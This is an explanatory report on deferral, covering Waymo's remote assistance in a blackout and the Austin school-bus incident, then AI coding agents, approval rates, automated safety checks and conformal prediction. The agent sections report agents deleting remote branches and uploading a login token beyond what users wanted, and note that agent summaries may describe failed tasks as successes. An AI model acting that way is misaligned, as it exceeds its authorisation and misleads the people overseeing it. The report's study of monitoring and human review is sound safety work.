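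Waymo cautions that some of the stops didn't concern dark signals, because the cars were stuck in traffic or behind another stationary vehicle. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, fewer than one crossing in four would have involved a long wait. Waymo also says it cannot always determine whether a car needed the help it received. The 96% counts cars that continued after an answer, including any that would have continued without one, so it doesn't show how many requests were necessary.

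The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. The city warns that its staff recorded incidents only when they had time, and that it can't fully separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the blackout.

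The two accounts are compatible, since most of the fleet got through most of the dark signals, but even a small share of long stops can do serious harm if one of the cars is in front of an ambulance. The event that overloaded the assistants also overloaded the hotline staff the city called to get the cars moved, which made matters worse.

### Why the requests arrived together

On an ordinary day, cars need help nearly independently of one another. Suppose a fleet makes an average of 1,000 independent requests an hour. The standard deviation is then about √1,000, or 32, so the hourly total would rarely exceed 1,100. A total of 1,500 would be 16 standard deviations above the average, which would practically never happen by chance alone.

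A blackout makes many cars uncertain for the same reason at the same time, so their requests for help are no longer independent. Heavy snow, a software update that makes the cars more cautious, or a large public event could do the same. A company that staffs for average demand plus a margin for random variation will have too few assistants on such a day.

Once requests arrive faster than assistants can answer them, waiting times grow quickly. Suppose 1,500 requests arrive in an hour and 35 free assistants can answer 1,050 of them, at two minutes each. The backlog grows by 450 an hour. After 20 minutes, 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait almost nine minutes.

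Judging by Waymo's own figures, its real capacity that evening was probably far below 8,400 requests an hour. If each of the day's 7,000 crossings had produced one request, 70 assistants taking 30 seconds per request could have answered them all in 50 minutes. A backlog formed, so there must have been longer requests, fewer free assistants, several requests from a car for one signal, or a very large share of requests within a short time. Waymo has not said which of these caused the backlog.

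Most of these requests may well have been false alarms. Waymo says its cars can recognise dark signals confidently in most contexts, and that it added the confirmation requests as a precaution during early deployment. A needless request took a few seconds of someone's time when the fleet was small, but with hundreds of cars in a blackout, it also delayed the necessary requests. Handovers cause more delay when more cars are waiting, so under the threshold rule, a threshold that is right on a quiet day can be too low during a surge.

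Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that staff can react sooner. It can also now mark a region as having a blackout, which informs every car there and reduces the number of requests. Because these requests have a common cause, one human decision replaces hundreds of separate answers. But one mistaken decision would affect every car in the region, so a car should still give priority to a working signal that it detects.

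Zoox instead monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, adds staff, moves requests to another centre or reduces the number of cars in service. That limits new requests but does not help a car already waiting at an intersection.

### The wrong answer in Austin

The blackout delayed answers, but in the Austin incident of January 12, 2026, a remote assistant gave a wrong answer. The assistant replied "No" to the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the stopped car drove on.

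According to the NTSB's preliminary account, it was a clear, dry morning. Three cars passed the bus after the Waymo stopped, and a fourth passed before the assistant replied. The assistant may have taken the moving traffic as a sign that the bus was not loading, but this is a guess. The NTSB had not determined the cause when it published the account in March. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

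Markey's office asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. Neither seems a likely explanation. The assistant answered from Novi, Michigan, and Waymo's median delay from its US centres is 150 milliseconds. The car was also standing still, and the bus's signals had been on long enough for several cars to pass.

The incident also shows why a car's ability to reject advice offers limited protection, since a car is least able to check an answer about the fact that made it uncertain. A car can reject a suggested path when its sensors detect a cyclist there. But to reject the answer in Austin, the software would have had to be confident that the bus's signals were active, and it had apparently sent the question because it was not. Its collision avoidance might still have made it brake for a child in its path, but by then it would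 already have been passing the bus illegally.

### The other school-bus violations

Waymo had already recalled its cars for passing school buses, but that problem had a different cause. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces it to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars stopped or slowed for a bus, calculated that they might be blocking it, and drove on to get out of the way while its signals were still active.

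Waymo linked this behaviour to 12 citations and no collisions. It installed new software between November 5 and 17 and filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 10. The cars now prioritise staying still for a school bus over getting out of its way.

The recall describes cars that had begun to respond correctly to the bus, so the defect was in their planning, and an uncertainty trigger based on perception would probably have missed it. In January, however, the car did call a human. The November software could have corrected the January error only if it also changed how the car used an assistant's answer, and the recall report mentions no such change.

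Violations continued after the update. Austin's school district had counted 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The NTSB later began investigating another violation from March (Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*).

On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after the update. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

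Education Week (2026) reports that some security videos show human drivers passing school buses alongside the driverless cars. That matters for comparing Waymo with human drivers, but to judge the handover we would need to know how many of the violations followed a wrong answer from an assistant. The public accounts identify only the one in January.

Markey had asked the companies for every crash or near miss to which remote assistance contributed. Motional replied that it had none. Waymo and May Mobility withheld the information as confidential, and Zoox referred to its public crash reports. Aurora, Nuro and Tesla described no events but did not say there had been none. The January case is public because the NTSB investigated it, so it does not show how common such errors are.

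### Combining missed hazards and wrong answers

A handover can fail because the system did not flag the hazard, or because it did and the human's answer was wrong or late. Let *s* be the share of hazards that the system flags, and *h* the share of human answers to those calls that are wrong or late. (In the threshold rule, *s* stood for the system's chance of error.) The share of hazards that end in failure is

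(1 − *s*) + *s* × *h*

The first term is the share of hazards the system misses, and the second is the share it flags but the human gets wrong. The next table uses invented values.

| Hazards flagged (*s*) | *h* = 2% | *h* = 5% | *h* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 21.6% | 24% | 36% |
| 95% | 6.9% | 9.8% | 24% |
| 99% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 20.8% |

If a system flags 95% of hazards and a fifth of the remote assistants' answers are wrong or late, 24% of hazards still end in failure. Improving detection to 99% would reduce failures only to 20.8%, while reducing wrong or late answers to 2% would reduce failures to 6.9%. If the system flags only 80% of hazards, even perfect assistants would leave 20% unresolved.

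A surge can change which column applies to a fleet within an hour. If 2% of answers are wrong and another 18% arrive too late to prevent harm, *h* is 20%, even though the assistants are no less accurate than before.

The formula assumes that the car follows every wrong answer. If the car rejects half of them, the 24% falls to 14.5%. The formula also counts every missed hazard as a failure, although some will cause no harm, and it leaves out harm from wrong answers to calls the car didn't need to make.

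### Measuring how often assistants are wrong

Companies check their assistants' work. Waymo measures correctness and handling time and reviews a sample of events. If an assistant makes a mistake, Waymo withdraws their certificate until they have retrained. Tesla audits randomly chosen requests. Motional records how often assistants complete a request successfully and how long it takes.

Overall accuracy can still be high when *h* is high, because few requests involve a real hazard. If 1% do, an assistant who approves everything would be right 99% of the time but wrong about every hazard. A developer therefore has to measure errors on hazards separately.

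The developer can do this as it does with reviewers of uneventful driving, by mixing recorded hazards into the assistants' normal work without telling them which requests are tests. By the rule of three, an assistant team would have to answer 150 such tests without an error to show that its error rate is below 2%. The tests should include busy periods and the end of long shifts. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work under eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. None of the companies' letters includes error rates that would show whether these differences affect accuracy.

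If managers measure handling time and reward fast answers, assistants have a reason to approve the car's proposal after a glance. A developer should set a separate speed target for each type of question, and set none where the car can safely wait.

### What the car does while it waits

A remote assistant often deals with a car that has already stopped, unlike a driver who has to take over a moving car within seconds. Whether the stopped car can safely stay there depends on the place. The next table lists a suggested default for each situation. These defaults draw partly on the companies' letters but are not any company's policy.

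| Situation | While waiting | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|
| Possible school bus with active signals | Stay still | Stay still until the software is confident that the signals are off |
| Dark traffic signal | Wait briefly at the stop line | Cross as at a four-way stop if the software is confident enough, or pull over before the intersection |
| Obstacle on a city street | Move out of the traffic lane if possible | Take another route, or wait there for field staff |
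| Unclear lane closure on a freeway | Slow down early and stay out of the doubtful lane | Leave at the next exit or stop on the shoulder |

Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe, for example by pulling off the freeway, whenever an assistant does not respond. The blackout shows that stopping is not always enough. A car waiting in an intersection may be safe for its passengers but block an ambulance, so the developer has to decide where the car stops as carefully as whether it stops. When there is a queue, assistants should first answer the cars that are blocking emergency vehicles or a traffic lane, rather than those that have waited longest.

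### How to word the question

The question in Austin covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, that its signals were off, or that the assistant could not see them. The car treated the answer as permission to drive on.

Separate questions would remove some of this ambiguity. The car could send the assistant two questions, whether the red lights are flashing and whether a stop arm is out, with "can't tell" as a possible answer to each. It should stay still unless the assistant confirms that the lights are off and the arms are folded in, so that a hasty or uncertain answer leaves it where it is.

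Flashing lights can be dark in a single frame, so the assistant should see a few seconds of video. If the car proposes a plan for approval, as Motional's cars do, this saves time but may encourage the assistant to agree. For questions with serious consequences, the developer could hide the car's proposal until the assistant has described the scene. These suggestions come from the Austin exchange, not from a trial, so a developer should compare different wordings on recorded events before adopting them.

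### When to require a second answer

An assistant's answer should change the software's estimate rather than replace it. Suppose the software gives a 60% probability that a bus's signals are active, and assistants are wrong 2% of the time, whichever answer is correct. After one "No", the probability that the signals are active is

(0.6 × 0.02) / (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.98) = 3%

That is probably too high a risk for driving past children. A second, independent "No" would reduce it to 0.06%. If assistants are wrong 20% of the time, the probability is 27% after one "No" and 9% after two.

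Two assistants who look at the same unclear image tend to make the same mistake, so a second assistant helps less than it would if their errors were independent. The second assistant should see newer images and should not see the first assistant's answer.

Requiring two answers to every question would double the workload and make a surge worse. A second answer makes sense where a wrong one could injure someone and the car can safely wait. A stopped school bus meets both conditions, but a dark signal in a blackout does not, because the waiting car blocks the road. The rule can also be one-sided, so that a single "Yes" keeps the car behind the stop arm and only two "No" answers let it move. School buses stop at about the same times each morning and afternoon, so the company would need extra assistants during those hours.

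## Designing and testing deferral in AI agents

An AI agent can usually wait for an answer, so its handovers lack the time pressure that makes them hard in a moving car. But an agent's own estimate of whether it will succeed is a poor guide to when it needs help. On 100 coding tasks, three leading models from around the end of 2025 predicted success at least twice as often as they achieved it. The people who answer also make mistakes, and in one study they approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. A developer therefore has to list the actions that always need a human, use an uncertainty trigger for the rest, and measure how often the trigger and the humans each fail.

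### What carries over from vehicles

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling other software services or sending messages to other agents. Anthropic makes the Claude models and Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Researchers call it deferral when an agent passes a decision to a human instead of acting. Deferral is a handover started by the system.

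Most of the arithmetic from vehicles applies unchanged to AI agents, but the time a human has to respond is very different. A driver who is reading may have seven seconds to take over, whereas an agent that has drafted an email can leave it unsent for an hour with little harm. Waiting can still be harmful, since an agent that stops halfway through reorganising a database may leave it unusable.

A car can also usually make itself safer by stopping, but an agent may complete a harmful, irreversible step before anyone can react. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal incident log. One agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are separate lines of work on a program that colleagues may share. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster.

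Finally, an agent may be unsure about what the user wants as well as about its own ability. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent issued a command to delete the remote ones, although the user may have meant only the local copies. The agent was able to delete branches, so a measure of its ability would have shown high confidence. Even very capable models can misunderstand what users want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted.

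An agent that is unsure what the user wants should ask the user, since only the user can say. When the doubt is about the agent's ability, an automated test or a specialist may give a better answer than the user.

Agents are easier to test than cars in that a developer can copy the files, run the same task with and without the human's answer, and compare the results. With cars, that comparison requires simulating how other road users would behave. The advantage disappears when the agent deals with outside people, because the developer can't observe how a customer would have reacted to an email that wasn't sent.

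### Guessing when the answer is unknown

A simple test of whether a model recognises its limits is to ask it factual questions and count how often it guesses. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, does this with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

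This is close to a rate of missed hazards. If a model should hand over every question it can't answer, GPT-6.2 Astra failed to do so 59% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 4% of the time. But the rate doesn't count false alarms, so a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%.

The figures also change quickly between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had dropped from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. The firm removed some questions in October, so the 51% and the later 59% may not be comparable.

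Even a current figure is only indirect evidence about agent work. The questions in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) test what a model can recall without tools or supporting documents. An agent that doesn't know a fact can often look it up, and one that isn't sure its code works can run it. Trying something that may fail is sensible when a test will catch the failure. The benchmark also doesn't cover uncertainty about what the user wants. A high rate is a reason to distrust a model's unprompted confidence, but a developer can't use it to decide where to set a trigger.

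### Predicted and actual success

A more direct test is to have an agent estimate its chance of completing a whole task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this with 100 software problems from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, where a solution changes about 107 lines of code on average. One agent attempted each problem, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success before, during or after the attempt. The second agent could read the files but not run tests.

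| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted after an ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUC, estimate before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUC, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUC, search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The AUCs, which measure how well the estimates separate successes from failures, are close to 0.5, the level of random guessing. This is a more serious problem for a trigger than the overconfidence, which a developer can correct by recording outcomes and converting a stated 73% into the actual success rate of 35%. But if successes and failures receive nearly the same estimates, the corrected figure will be about 35% for almost every task, and no threshold will separate the successes from the failures.

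Suppose a developer sends work to a human whenever the estimate is below 70%. With ordinary review, this trigger would miss 72% of the failed attempts, because their estimates were 70% or higher. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced that share to 45% but raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT-5.2-Codex, looking for bugs lowered the estimates for good and bad work by nearly the same amount, so it added no information. For the other two models, it lowered the estimates for bad work more, though the difference could be due to chance.

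Growing doubt during a task was no more useful. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters. It fell by 46 points in attempts that succeeded and 38 points in attempts that failed, so a trigger based on falling confidence would have interrupted many attempts that went on to succeed.

A second opinion from another model would not have solved the problem either. Before the attempts began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

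Newer models have replaced these three, and 100 tasks are too few to rank the methods reliably. Kaddour and colleagues also used only prompts, and they suggest training a separate model to judge the work. The BMW disengagement data gives some reason to expect this to help, because models trained on recorded failures did much better there than a substitute network's uncertainty did.

### Questions about unclear requests

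Agents do not reliably ask for clarification when a request is vague. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes this partly to training, in which developers mainly teach language models to answer questions rather than to notice missing information.

Telling a model to ask when necessary may not be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given such prompts either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They therefore trained a model with two rewards, one for asking only about ambiguous requests and one for asking useful questions. The second reward depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer:

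gain = ln *P*(correct answer, given the reply) − ln *P*(correct answer, without the reply)

A separate, fixed model supplies both probabilities. If a reply raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the gain is ln 4, or about 1.4. If the question was so vague that the reply leaves the probability at 20%, the gain is zero. A developer could use the same measure to find questions that take up a person's time without helping the agent, at least on test tasks with known answers.

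*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) also summarises benchmarks that test when agents ask questions. On LHAW, which contains 285 tasks with missing information, models followed very different asking strategies. HiL-Bench deducts points both for needless questions and for failures to ask. That design is better for choosing a trigger, because a benchmark that penalises only missed questions would favour an agent that always asks.

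Users also need to be able to answer the agent's questions. In a study of 700 underspecified software tasks with simulated users, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that answerable questions tended to concern behaviour the user could observe. Users often would not know the answers to questions about a program's internal state. Extra questions wasted effort, and their answers could fill the agent's working text with irrelevant information.

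### Questions and interruptions in everyday use

Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, according to Anthropic's analysis of 500,000 sessions. It also asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A working uncertainty trigger would also lead to more questions on complex tasks, but Anthropic warns that the agent may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking needless questions.

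Uncertainty seems to explain only some of the questions Claude Code stopped to ask. In 35% of stops, it offered a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asked about a vague or incomplete request. In another 12%, it asked for missing passwords or access. An agent can detect that these are missing without estimating its confidence, much as a car detects a broken sensor. In 11%, it asked for approval, which a fixed rule could have triggered.

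As people gain experience with Claude Code, they give it more freedom but also interrupt it more often. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rise from about 5% of turns to 9%, where a turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks, which would need more correction.

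These interruptions resemble a safety driver's takeovers. About 32% of them supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, and these may be cases where the agent missed a hazard. If that share is the same for new and experienced users, such corrections occur in roughly 1.6% to 2.9% of turns. The estimate leaves out mistakes that the user did not notice at the time.

Human supervision also appears to decrease as tasks become more complex. In traffic from businesses that build their own agents on Claude, a human was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true shares may be lower.

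The number of questions users get from an agent depends heavily on the product's design. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has a mode in which a separate model reviews risky actions. The agent receives an explanation for each refusal and can often find a safer way to continue. Only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user. Some of Cursor's business customers previously had about 40% of actions blocked.

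### What approval rates show about attention

For most of its history, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each command. Users approved 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode replaces most of the requests with an automated check.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97% of commands, but so will a user who approves that share at random. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests they read plans more closely than commands. But people can also reject a sound plan because they prefer another, so the two rates aren't directly comparable as measures of attention.

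Measuring how carefully people review requests requires some requests whose correct answer is already known. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

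Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on code they cared about, so developers with something to lose may well do better. The experiment still shows that people can approve requests with little review, and that a long series of requests can be a poor safeguard.

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated check let through, so adding a routine human approval after the check would have stopped very few more.

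Auto mode's check uses a separate model to judge, from the user's messages and the agent's commands, whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. It ignores the agent's confidence, so it is not an uncertainty trigger. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, the check missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had correctly identified the danger but mistaken something the user had said for permission, so it misjudged what the user wanted, as the agent had.

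### Conformal prediction

Unlike the methods described so far, a statistical technique called conformal prediction can guarantee an agent's success rate, under certain assumptions. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used it in *Robots That Ask For Help* to decide when a robot should ask a human what to do next.

For each instruction, a language model generates four possible next steps, and the researchers add a fifth option for "not listed here". The model assigns a probability to each. The robot keeps every option whose probability reaches a cutoff. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, it asks the human to choose.

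The cutoff comes from calibration cases for which people have marked the correct option. For each case, the researchers calculate

score = 1 − (probability the model gave to the correct option)

A high score means the model gave the correct option little probability. With *N* cases and a permitted failure rate *ε*, the method sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up. If that score is *q*, the cutoff is 1 − *q*.

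For example, with 400 cases and a permitted failure rate of 15%, the position is 401 × 0.85, which rounds up to 341. If the 341st score is 0.7, the cutoff is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. When the robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave, it may give a probability of 55% to the plastic bowl and 35% to the metal one. Both pass the cutoff, so the robot asks. If it gives 85% to the plastic bowl, only that option passes, and the robot acts.

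The guarantee relies on a simple argument about ranks. If a new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 positions. The chance that it is no higher than the 341st calibration score is therefore at least 341/401, or 85%. In that event, the correct option passes the cutoff, and the robot either acts on it or offers it to the human. (An unlucky calibration set can still give a poor cutoff. To be 99% sure of reaching 85%, the researchers calibrate for a stricter failure rate, which works out at about 11%.)

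In a test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time, against a target of 85%. It asked for help in 67% of cases. Without help, it was right 62% of the time. GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, also met the target, but the share of cases needing help rose to 86%. The guarantee holds even for a badly calibrated model, but people then have to answer more requests for help.

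It also assumes that the human always answers correctly. If people gave wrong answers to 5% of the questions in the kitchen test, up to another 3.4% of tasks would fail, and the guaranteed success rate would fall from 85% to just under 82%.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases. A robot could fail at every task of a rare and dangerous kind and still meet the target if it did well on common ones. Developers should therefore calibrate separately for each kind of task where failure is especially harmful.

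*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that applying the method separately at each step of a long task gives no guarantee for the whole task. If each of 20 independent steps has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 36%. Ren and colleagues instead gave each calibration task a single score, based on the step where the model gave the correct option its lowest probability, so their guarantee covers the complete sequence.

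### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

The rank argument fails if an agent meets a kind of work that was not in the calibration set. Rahaman (2026) writes in *When Environments Shift* that the guarantees "collapse" once the environment changes.

A small change from the calibration conditions does only limited damage to the guarantee. *C-GRPO* (2026) gives a bound based on total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between two sets of conditions. If the distance between the calibration cases and the new cases is 0.1, a guarantee of 88% can fall to 78% but no lower. A developer has to estimate that distance, and an unfamiliar danger may not show up in the features used to estimate it.

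Sometimes the method gives a sign that conditions have changed. When *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) calibrated models on one set of security data and tested them on another, no option passed the cutoff in 96% to 100% of cases. The developer can see this without knowing any correct answers. But a robot that asks for help unless exactly one option passes would then send nearly every case to a human, causing a surge like the one during San Francisco's blackout.

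A change in conditions can also make a threshold too cautious. *Green SARC* (2026), which covers limits on the cost of agents' work, calibrated a threshold on short conversations and applied it to long ones. The threshold covered 98.8% of cases instead of the intended 90%, and so rejected work needlessly. A version that adjusts the threshold as results come in brought coverage back to 90.0%.

The usual adaptive rule is

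*αₜ₊₁* = *αₜ* + *γ*(*α* − *errₜ*)

Here *α* is the target failure rate, *αₜ* is the rate currently used to set the cutoff, and *errₜ* is 1 if the correct option failed to pass the cutoff and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and *γ* = 0.01, each failure lowers *αₜ* by 0.9 percentage points, which makes the agent ask more often, and each success raises it by 0.1 points. These changes balance when one case in ten is a failure. To apply this rule, the developer must know whether each case was a failure, and they often don't know this for work that no human looked at.

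Rahaman suggests using something observable, such as traffic density, to generate artificial calibration cases for current conditions. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) recommends monitoring the thresholds over a rolling window and recalibrating when they drift too far. In *CoFineLLM* (2025), success rates held up without such a correction, even on robot missions that differed from the calibration cases. That is encouraging, but results on those missions don't extend the guarantee to others.

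### Deciding when the agent asks

Because the agent's confidence and statistical guarantees are both unreliable on unfamiliar work, a developer should first list the actions that always need a human. The list should include actions that could do serious harm and that nobody can undo, such as deleting shared data, paying an outside party, publishing private files or widening someone's access rights. The rule should apply to an action's effect rather than the wording of a command, because an agent can write a deletion into a script and then run it.

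The list of actions that require approval has to be short. In Anthropic's data on agents that other businesses built, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but at that rate an agent that takes 100 actions per task would still need nearly one approval per task. Developers can shorten the list by making more actions reversible, for example by moving deleted files to a holding folder or delaying outgoing emails for ten minutes.

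The uncertainty trigger covers all other cases. It should score doubt about the request separately from doubt about the agent's ability, and the developer should test both scores against recorded outcomes. The cost rule used for vehicles then sets the threshold for deferring to a human.

A two-stage trigger can reduce the number of questions. The first stage of Anthropic's automated check is a quick filter that wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. A slower second stage reviews only the flagged actions, and it cut the false-alarm rate to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of overeager actions that were missed from 6.6% to 17%, so a developer should measure both kinds of error before adding a second stage.

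While the agent waits for an answer, it should save its work and continue only with parts of the task that don't depend on that answer. It must never treat silence as approval. If stopping halfway would leave a system unusable, the agent should ask before it starts. If no human is available, it should end the task in a safe state, as Claude Code does when its check keeps blocking actions in a session with no user present.

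Limiting how many questions an agent can ask protects people's attention. An agent that reaches the limit should pause the task for a human to review, because if it kept working without asking, it would be guessing on the questions it was most uncertain about. Claude Code has a similar limit for blocked actions and turns to the user after three in a row or 20 in a session.

The agent should also group related questions, preferably in a plan at the start, since users seem to examine plans more closely than single commands. It should ask about irreversible actions separately so that users don't approve one along with a group of harmless items.

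### Ten thousand tasks, worked through

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks, of which 200 would go wrong without help. The uncertainty trigger catches 70% of those 200 and also fires on 10% of the other 9,800. This gives

- 140 necessary questions and 60 misses
- 980 false alarms
- 1,120 questions in total, or 56 hours of work at three minutes each.

One question in eight is necessary. If reviewers catch the problem in 90% of the necessary questions, they prevent 126 errors and miss 14. Adding the 60 cases where the agent failed to ask, 74 tasks go wrong instead of 200. That is 37%, which matches the result of the combined formula for missed hazards and wrong answers. Each prevented error takes about 27 minutes of human time.

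The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| | Questions | Hours | Misses | Errors reviewers let through | Tasks that go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Example above | 1,120 | 56 | 60 | 14 | 74 |
| Fires on only 2% of the other tasks | 336 | 17 | 60 | 14 | 74 |
| Reviewers catch 13.6% | 1,120 | 56 | 60 | 121 | 181 |
| Trigger with an AUC of 0.64 | 1,024 | 51 | 156 | 4 | 160 |

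The fourth row uses the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, at which 56 hours of review would prevent only 19 errors. The last row uses the best AUC for an agent's own estimate in Kaddour and colleagues' study. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a trigger that weak catches only about 22% of the failures when it fires on 10% of the other tasks. The trigger in the example would need an AUC of about 0.90, so a developer should not assume that asking an agent how confident it is will work nearly as well.

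The table also leaves out harm from needless questions. If reviewers gave a damaging answer to 1% of the 980 false alarms, about ten more tasks would go wrong.

### Testing surges, reviewers and unflagged work

Many agents run on the same model and use the same tools, so one change can make them all uncertain at once. If a redesigned website caused the trigger to fire on half of the 10,000 tasks, reviewers would have 5,000 questions to answer, which would take 250 hours. Before release, the developer should replay a normal day's tasks with an important tool switched off or altered. The test should check whether every waiting agent stays in a safe state and whether the most urgent questions reach a person first.

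The developer can measure how often reviewers catch problems by mixing in questions with known answers, as Anthropic did. If reviewers catch 90 out of 100 seeded problems, their true catch rate is probably between 83% and 94%. In the example, they would then let through between 8 and 24 errors. Some of the seeded questions should come late in long sessions, because that is when the testers' attention was lowest. Answers to seeded questions should not be able to trigger real actions.

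Finally, reviewers have to check a random sample of the 8,880 tasks on which the trigger did not fire. These tasks contain the 60 misses, so a sample of 300 would include about two. If reviewers found none in that sample, the 3/*n* bound would still allow a miss rate of up to 1%, or about 89 missed errors. Reviewers should examine the files, messages and records that the agent changed rather than its summary, which may describe a failed task as a success. The developer should also use the audit results to recalibrate the trigger, because otherwise its calibration will be based only on tasks it already flags.
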